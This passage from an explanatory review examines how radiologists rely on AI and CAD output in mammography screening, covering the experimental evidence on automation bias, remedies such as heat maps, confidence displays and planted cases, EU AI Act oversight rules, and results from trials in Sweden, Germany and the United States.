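| The AI gives a low score to a faint shadow of a kind it cannot assess | 40% | a tenth of the odds | nothing | 40% | 27% |

In the first case, she should act but doesn't, because she gives the AI too little weight. In the second, she acts on a harmless shadow after counting the same evidence twice. In the third, she drops a suspicion she should have kept, which seems to have happened with many of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' study. Her attitude to the AI is the same in all three cases. The cases differ in how much information the AI has that she lacks, and she can't see that from its output.

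Asking the radiologist to trust the AI more would correct the first case but make the other two worse, and asking her to trust it less would do the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in most of their cases, it would be better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone than to show the radiologist the AI's prediction.

The fall from 71% to 39% in Taib and colleagues' study shows how much worse readers can do when an AI misses something. The fall alone can't show that readers gave the AI too much weight, since that depends on how much they gained when it was right. Reading chest X-rays is also a different task from screening, and nobody seems to have estimated these weights for mammogram readers.

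### Which radiologists gain

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment to find what those who benefited had in common. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over 15 kinds of finding, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, compared with unaided errors of 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

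Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in the chest and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists gained from AI assistance. Dratsch and colleagues found that experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions. The two findings may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong predictions. If inexperienced radiologists gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, the net effect may be much the same at every level of experience.

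When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and their gain from AI on different patients, skill also predicted little of the gain. When they used the same patients for both, the less accurate radiologists appeared to benefit much more, but this was due to luck. Luck may also explain part of the finding that prompts hindered the best readers in the R2 trial.

The AI's accuracy was a better predictor of whether it helped. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists', radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors grew by nearly 17 points, though this happened in only 371 judgements. Probabilities that were somewhat too low did less harm than ones that were too high, and often even helped. In the mammography results, low scores did the damage. The difference seems to come from which cases were counted. Many of the 15 findings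 were uncommon, and lowering a radiologist's estimate usually helps when a finding is absent. Taib and colleagues counted cancers, where lowering the estimate is dangerous.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to all 227 radiologists and added a measure of self-knowledge, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her actual accuracy. Of two equally accurate radiologists, the one with the smaller gap tended to gain more from the AI, by about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation in the gap. This fits the idea that using advice well requires knowing when one is likely to be wrong. The evidence is thin, because the association was not significant under two other ways of measuring the gap or in the subsample of 140.

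### How a laboratory changes the result

All these experiments took place outside patient care, and the mammography experiments used sets with a high proportion of cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured how such a set affects readers. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms from ordinary Swedish screening, half of them from women who were found to have cancer within two years. They followed the practice of a screening unit, with two readers for each case and a discussion of any case that either had flagged. They read the set first without AI and again six weeks later with it.

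| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory with AI | 75% | 86% |

The laboratory readers caught many more cancers than the original readers, but they also recalled a third of the healthy women. They were different people and lacked earlier images, but the researchers think the results differed mainly because the laboratory readers gradually sensed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for recall. The AI, which its users had calibrated for ordinary screening, then partly reversed this shift. It led the readers to find 16 cancers they had missed before and to miss 39 they had caught. Double reading did not prevent those misses, presumably because both readers saw the same AI output, which was also available during the discussion.

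Laboratory experiments with more cancers than ordinary screening probably exaggerate the harm done when an AI fails to mark a cancer. Readers in the laboratory have many faint suspicions that they would not act on at work, and they can only drop a suspicion because of the AI if they had it in the first place. Some of the 39 lost cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have missed anyway.

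Rarity can also have the opposite effect, since people miss more of what they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments showed this, puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%, in a comment reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). A reader who rarely finds cancer may be more willing to accept a negative result from an AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' figures suggest that the first effect is large, but their experiment could not measure the second with an AI in ordinary screening.

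Because the AI is wrong so often in these experiments, each error probably appears to do less harm than it would in a clinic. Taib and colleagues' AI failed to mark the cancer correctly in 14 women and rightly left only 6 unmarked. Anyone who noticed this would stop being reassured by a low score. In the earlier example of a machine that finds 90% of cancers, only about one low score in 800 was wrong, so a reader might go for months without seeing an error. She would have much more reason to trust low scores and much less practice at catching a wrong one.

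The total harm depends on how many errors the AI makes. In that example, the AI misses 11 of 110 cancers. If readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those 11, they would miss three or four more cancers. To make up for that, the AI would have to raise readers' sensitivity on the other 99 cancers by about 3.6 points. The AI could therefore still improve readers' overall performance in practice, despite the loss in the laboratory.

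The absence of patients could bias the results either way. Readers who know that no woman will come to harm may check less carefully and follow the machine more. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign of this, since their radiologists did about as well as those who had originally reported the same X-rays, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But a needless recall in a laboratory also harms no one, which encourages readers to recall freely and so leaves more correct recalls that wrong AI advice could reverse. Experiments without patients also can't reproduce the worry a reader might have in a clinic about having to explain why she overruled a machine that turned out to be right.

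Deception is a concern mainly in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The AI's first suggestions were all correct and its description was false, which probably made readers trust it more than they would trust an unfamiliar product at work. Experiments cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that what people are told about a detection aid affects how much they over-rely on it. Invented errors can also fall on easy mammograms that no real AI would get wrong, where a wrong suggestion can reduce a reader's accuracy more. But a blatant error may make her suspicious and protect her from the next one. Taib and colleagues avoided invented errors by using genuine ones, although they still chose how many to include.

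Ten correct suggestions are also very few compared with the thousands a reader sees in a year with a working system. Taib and colleagues acknowledge that their readers had little experience of using AI, and Yu and colleagues could not test whether radiologists learned to use the predictions better over time. In Hall's report, Clauser is concerned that experienced radiologists who have got used to a system that performs well may not notice when an update to the software or the X-ray machine makes it perform worse.

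## Experiments on making readers check the machine

To discourage readers from accepting the machine's mistakes, a screening programme could change what the machine shows them, when it shows it, or what the programme asks them to do. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but seldom with readers of screening mammograms. Many of the experiments report only whether people made more correct decisions, which doesn't necessarily show whether they got better at spotting the machine's mistakes.

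### Relying less and relying better

Suppose a machine gives advice on 100 cases and is correct in 80 of them. The reader accepts or rejects each piece of advice, and she decides correctly if she accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. The invented figures below show three ways a remedy might change her decisions.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
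|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 64 (80%) | 8 (40%) | 72 |
| She relies less on all advice | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 |
| She relies more on all advice | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 |
| She tells right advice from wrong better | 68 (85%) | 12 (60%) | 80 |

A simple measure of how selectively she relies on advice is the share of right advice she accepts minus the share of wrong advice she accepts. With no remedy, this gap is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points. It stays at 20 points if she relies less on all advice (70% minus 50%) or more on all of it (90% minus 70%). It grows only in the last row, to 45 points.

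The reader who relies more on all advice makes six more correct decisions than she would with no remedy, but only because the machine is usually right. She also accepts two more of its mistakes. If those are missed cancers, the programme might prefer no remedy. If an experiment reports only accuracy, its results can't show whether a reader has learned to distinguish right advice from wrong or just relies more on all of it.

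### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of the image that influenced the score, which should let a reader reject a high score that came from something harmless. Radiologists often ask for heat maps. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

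In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. About half of the radiologists saw only an AI's score, and the others also saw a heat map. In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of circuit boards for defects.

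| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |

The factory workers became much better at telling right advice from wrong, while the radiologists mostly relied more on all of it. The radiologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. According to the paper's discussion, however, both groups followed right predictions more and overruled wrong ones more. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) repeats this as evidence that heat maps help clinicians, although the radiologists' figures contradict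 the claim about overruling wrong predictions.

Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from the healthy patients. The averages imply that specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, which is useful because false alarms lead to needless scans. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so the fall in overruled mistakes is uncertain.

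The experiment closest to screening found no benefit from explaining the AI's suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to give each breast on 15 mammograms a BI-RADS category. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open both the heat map and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Across this experiment and a companion one on warnings, radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

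The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the experiment barely tested the bar chart, which was the fuller explanation. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, and AI-generated ones can look stranger. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, readers found the heat map unintuitive because it mainly coloured the border around a tumour, while they looked at the lesion itself. The radiographers in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* disagreed with the AI's heat maps 45.8% of the time. An odd heat map is poor evidence of a mistake if the maps often look odd when the AI's output is right.

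### Why a plausible explanation can mislead

Current AI systems can also explain their advice in words. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the image, the advice came with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both.

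When the advice was wrong, participants with only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less than those with both. Yet participants ranked the written explanations highest and the heat maps lowest. They also thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the same model produced all the advice.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the explanation was comparatively accurate but the diagnosis was wrong, participants who read it were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. This can happen because a correct description of an image can support a wrong diagnosis. For example, an AI might diagnose bleeding in the lungs and point to hazy shadows on both sides. A doctor who finds the shadows may feel that she has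 checked the diagnosis, but an infection or excess fluid can also cause such shadows, so finding them doesn't rule out either one.

How much a plausible explanation should reassure her depends on how often wrong answers come with one. In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers have a plausible explanation. If 80% of its wrong answers do too, the chance that a plausibly explained answer is right is

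0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 82%

If only 30% of the AI's wrong answers have a plausible explanation, an answer with a plausible explanation has a 92% chance of being right. Kayser and colleagues trained their model on explanations taken from real radiology reports, so it may well write like a radiologist even when it is wrong. The chance would then be closer to 82%. If the doctor responds as though it were 92%, the explanation has made her trust the AI too much.

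Other experiments show a similar pattern. The six radiology experts in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) trusted a wrong prediction more if it came with an explanation. In Wagner and Schlippe's *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), half of the 33 physicians surveyed trusted false AI diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations did not help 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure to recognise that an AI was biased. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they were given both the biased advice and its explanations, so the fall doesn't show that the explanations caused harm.

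In a decision-making experiment outside medicine, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, these results do not establish that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

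### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation can save a reader work if she can check it faster than she could read the whole image, and if checking it usually reveals whether the machine is wrong. The heat maps of circuit boards met both conditions, because each marked one spot where a worker who knew the product could see whether a component was missing. A radiologist can look at a coloured patch of lung just as quickly, but may find it as ambiguous as before.

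A heat map is even less helpful when the AI finds nothing. To check that a mammogram shows no cancer, the reader has to do a full reading, searching both breasts in both views. Heat maps should therefore help more with false alarms than with missed cancers, and in Senoner and colleagues' experiment the gain did come from healthy patients. A better explanation for a low score might be "this density has not changed since 2023", with the earlier image beside it. The reader could check that in seconds, though it would give her no information about the rest of the breast.

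Combining explanations may also help. When the explanation was as accurate as the advice, Kayser and colleagues' participants did 4.5 points better with text and a heat map than with a heat map alone. Over all cases, however, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Participants took 43.1 seconds per image with the combination, compared with 36.0 without any explanation. For a reader with 5,000 examinations a year, seven extra seconds on each would add about ten hours. Senoner and colleagues' heat maps did not measurably slow their radiologists.

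### Showing how confident the machine is

A machine could show readers which of its answers to check by displaying how certain it is of each one. In the BI-RADS 4 experiment, which concerned lesions suspicious enough for a biopsy, a heat map alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but a heat map shown with the AI's certainty improved it by 2.8% (confidence interval 1.5% to 4.0%). The displayed certainty also had the most influence on whether readers were willing to change a diagnosis. The experiment probably had only about four readers, judging by the p-values for its correlations between personality and changes of mind. The average gain also doesn't show what readers did when the AI was confident and wrong.

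The main danger of having an AI mark its outputs as sure or unsure is that it will mark some errors as sure. Suppose that it marks 900 of 1,000 outputs as sure and 100 as unsure, and that 2% of the sure ones and 30% of the unsure ones are wrong. A reader who examines only the unsure ones does a tenth of the checking and has a chance to catch 30 of the 48 errors. The other 18 are marked as sure, which discourages her from checking them.

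According to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), many errors by chest X-ray systems are silent, in that the wrong output looks as confident as a right one. No earlier study appears to have tested whether explanations detect such errors better than confidence does when a system moves to another hospital. Readers may also give too much weight to uncertain AI predictions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists became less accurate when they saw such predictions. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found both good and bad effects in the 53 studies that included explanations or displays of uncertainty.

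### Deciding before seeing the output

A reader who judges the mammogram before seeing the machine's output can form at least one opinion the machine has not influenced. In the R2 trial, readers were supposed to look at the films first, but nothing made them commit to a decision. In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and tended to do so in the second half of their time on a case. They still followed wrong suggestions, so looking first without committing seems to offer little protection.

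A laboratory experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* tested a stricter order, in which students searched images for targets and saw the software's finding only after selecting a suspicious region. This brought a small benefit when targets were rare and none when they were common, and the software's misses no longer affected how participants performed. The researchers called the results preliminary. Software used this way also can't alert a reader to a cancer she has overlooked, because it shows its findings only for regions she has already selected.

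A programme could instead have the reader record a decision on the whole examination, then show her all the AI's marks and let her add a recall but not withdraw one. In Taib and colleagues' study, this rule would have prevented the fall in detection from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI missed, provided that readers searched just as carefully when they knew they would see the AI's output. But readers would also be unable to withdraw their false alarms. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' laboratory, specificity was 86% with AI and 67% without it, and most of that improvement would be lost under the rule. The rule stops readers from withdrawing a recall because of a low AI score, but it doesn't help them tell which low scores are wrong.

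Readers who commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's can still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed the category, their reasons were fairly evenly split: the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or they had another or an unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Recording both the initial and final decisions would let a screening programme count how often each reader changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

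Requiring a full reading of every examination before the machine can help takes time. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research in which readers who saw CAD output from the start worked faster than readers without it, but found fewer cancers. A programme probably has to give up at least some of the time saved to avoid missing those cancers.

### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to give, and they might make readers less trusting and therefore more careful. But a general warning applies equally to right and wrong advice, so if it has any effect, it may just make readers rely less on all the advice.

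In a companion experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both, or no video, before they read the mammograms. The four groups made similar numbers of errors. However, the two experiments had seven groups in total, so each had about 13 radiologists if the groups were equal in size. Thirteen radiologists who each saw eight wrong suggestions would have made 104 decisions on them, so few that the experiment could easily have missed an improvement from 28% correct to 40%. The result is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

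*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared tutorials that introduced radiologists to an AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans. Neither the kind of tutorial nor the kind of AI output significantly changed their assessments. After seeing the AI's findings, the radiologists changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of them. Their confidence mostly rose.

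These results agree with Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier conclusion that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. However, the experiments did not test training in a particular machine's weaknesses. The videos contained general facts about AI in medicine, which can't help a reader decide whether to doubt a low score on a faint distortion. Showing readers twenty distortions that their own system had missed might help more.

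### Making readers answerable

People who expect to justify a decision may look for better evidence before they make it. Few studies have tested this directly with image readers, so the main evidence comes from general decision experiments. In a simulated flight task, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Unlike those participants, a mammogram reader may have no better source to consult.

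Paying people for accuracy is a weaker form of accountability, and it has had little effect. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the most accurate fifth of their participants, but participants as a whole still accepted too much wrong advice when it came with written explanations. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. But nobody in these experiments had to explain a decision to a colleague or a patient.

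The effect on readers probably depends on what they have to justify. A reader who must justify every missed cancer may recall more women, including many healthy ones. If she must justify every disagreement with the AI, agreeing with it is easiest. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also mention research suggesting that experts may reject good advice because they feel strongly accountable for their own decisions. To encourage readers to tell good advice from bad, a programme would have to ask for reasons both when a reader follows the machine against her first judgement and when she overrules it. Writing those reasons takes time, and an explanation supplied by the AI could make it easier to justify following the AI even when it is wrong.

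### Planting known cases

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screeners at once whether they spotted them. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get the prompt feedback that mammogram readers lack.

Planting easy cancers doesn't seem to help by itself. In *Assessing the effect of a true-positive recall case in screening mammography* (2014), eight radiologists read two sets of 40 mammograms. One set contained four abnormal cases, and the other contained six, including two easy cancers placed three and five cases before a subtle one. The easy cancers were meant to prepare readers to see the subtle one, but they did not, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds*. At least a tenth of the cases in each set were abnormal, so the experiment is weak evidence about screening, where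 fewer than 1 in 100 are.

To make cancer that common in English screening, a programme would have to insert about 100 known cancer cases for every 1,000 women screened, which would increase readers' work by a tenth. Evans and colleagues inserted only 50 cases over nine months.

Far fewer planted cases could correct a reader's idea of how reliable the machine is. In the earlier example, the reader heard about only 26 of 30 cancers. The machine had flagged 24 of them, so its sensitivity looked like 92% instead of 80%. A programme could plant four old interval cancers that the machine had missed, then tell her what they were. She would then know of 30 cancers, and her estimate would be right. Four extra cases in 5,000 would add almost no work. But if the programme planted 40, the machine's sensitivity would look like 36% (24 of 66), and she might start to ignore it.

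Nobody seems to have tried planting misses among the cases that screening readers see. Doing so should help readers calibrate their trust in the machine, but they would learn when to distrust it only if the planted misses had something recognisable in common, such as faint distortions in dense breasts. Staff would have to ensure that no planted case led to a letter to a patient. Radiologists may accept the idea if the results stay fairly private. *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening* describes a survey of about 150 radiologists, in which 97% thought the radiologist should receive the feedback and 57% thought a radiology supervisor should.

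Remedies for reader fatigue may address the wrong problem. Health Imaging describes a randomised British study in which two readers read the same batch of mammograms in different orders, so that they would be freshest for different cases. Varying the order brought no benefit, and readers' accuracy did not decline over the day. Readers can apparently stay attentive and still miss cancers because cancer is rare or the machine has reassured them.

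### What European law will ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on that output.

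These requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the same date for high-risk AI covered by product safety law.

The experiments give little reason to think that knowing a machine can err is enough to make readers check it. Radiologists who had just watched a video about AI's pitfalls made about as many errors as those who had not, and many participants in Skitka and colleagues' first flight experiment followed an aid they knew was fallible. Both experiments used brief warnings, so longer training may do better. But even readers who know about automation bias can't use that knowledge to identify which low scores are wrong.

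The Article's requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output seems more promising, since readers in the BI-RADS 4 experiment improved when they could see how certain the AI was. Hospitals could also take some of the burden off individual readers. An editorial by Clauser, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), recommends that hospitals routinely audit their AI's performance, especially after updates. If readers recorded a decision before seeing the AI's output, the same audit could measure how often they accept correct and incorrect advice.

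## Results from screening programmes and trials in routine care

Experiments can show how a machine's mistakes change readers' decisions, but not whether women's outcomes improve once a screening programme adopts it. American hospitals widely adopted CAD before anyone had good evidence of its effect on outcomes. European programmes have studied current AI at an earlier stage of adoption, and the results so far are better than those for CAD.

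### How CAD spread in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising studies with test sets. In 2001, radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and it came to cost more than $400 million a year.

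A large study of CAD in everyday practice appeared only in 2007. Researchers followed 43 mammography facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Seven of the facilities began using the R2 ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare results at those facilities before and after.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
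| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. CAD led to an estimated 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. In the British trial, the same product had not changed the recall rate. American readers may have found prompts harder to dismiss because they worried more about lawsuits.

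A larger study in 2015 covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, about four fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was about 91.5% and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000, both with and without CAD.

For the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a radiologist who catches 87.3% of cancers unaided, this would mean a fall to about 78%, with an interval from 67% to 87%. CAD's failure to prompt some cancers could have caused such a fall. But half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations, so the ones they read without it were a small and perhaps unusual minority.

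In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the larger study, Fenton (2015) urged Congress to stop paying for the technology. He also wanted society to delay broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they work in practice.

English researchers had compared CAD with a second reader. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, they randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to single reading with CAD, or to both. Among the women who had both, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). So CAD looked about as good as a second reader in England, although it added nothing measurable to a single reader in America. Perhaps the English readers used the prompts better, or perhaps the second reader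 added little. In either case, a programme needs to know what CAD would replace before it can judge whether CAD is worth having.

### A Swedish trial of AI triage

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which Gommers and colleagues reported on in 2026, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software first scored each examination. One radiologist then read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, all with the software's help, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

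About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 women, that makes 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in the trial. A radiologist still read every examination and could disagree with the AI, but the AI's score had already determined whether a second radiologist would read it too.

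The table combines the interval-cancer results with the detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That is the difference between the two interval-cancer rates, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did show that, if narrowly. They did not show that AI reduces them.

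The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates imply roughly these numbers:

sensitivity with AI = 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

sensitivity without AI = 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screens. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, some might never have harmed the woman, and chance may account for a few. Sensitivity rises whichever explanation applies. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the group screened without AI, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%.

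Some evidence suggests that the earlier detection was useful. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control group 89, and fewer of them were large (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional cancers found at screening were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this to suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. But such cancers may also be small when screening finds them, so only longer follow-up can show whether the panel is right.

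### A German study in which readers chose whether to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which involved 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. An examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one reader used the AI viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

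The AI tagged more than half of the examinations "normal" in the list of cases waiting for a reader, though readers could override the tag. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked on the image, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. As usual in Germany, a consensus conference decided on recall if either reader found an examination suspicious.

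After statistical adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The results depend heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the detection rate was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis to correct for who read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it. Several checks gave similar results. This makes a benefit plausible, but random assignment would have provided better evidence.

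More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

### What readers did with the tags and alerts

PRAIM also provides rare data on disagreements between readers and AI in ordinary screening. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations met the threshold for an alert. Readers saw 2,233 alerts, because they already found the other examinations suspicious. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues will not know how many of those women had cancer until they have analysed two to three years of follow-up.

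The "normal" tag could lead readers to miss cancers. The AI rated examinations in both groups, including those read without its viewer, so researchers can compare how many cancers readers in each group found among examinations it rated normal.

| Examinations the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
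| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, but they found 20. The tag might have reassured them, as low scores seem to have done in the laboratory. However, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 15. The tag was also visible in the list of cases, so a radiologist who opened a "normal" examination and saw something odd may have switched to her usual viewer to report it, which would put the cancer in the control group. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" tags, which would be unexpected if they were simply less suspicious. The comparison justifies investigating the tag, but it doesn't show that the tag caused readers to miss cancers.

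Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. The average for the "normal" ones was 39 seconds. At that average, reading all 154,891 once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found, and a second reading doubles this. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the reading work would have fallen by more than half.

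That calculation makes a fairly good case for leaving such examinations to the AI, but it is partly circular. It counts only the cancers that readers found among examinations tagged "normal". If readers found few because the tag led them to look only briefly, the tag partly caused the low yield. Interval cancers would show how many cancers both the AI and the readers missed.

### When only the AI was suspicious

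In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%).

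Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later looked at what the discussions had decided.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
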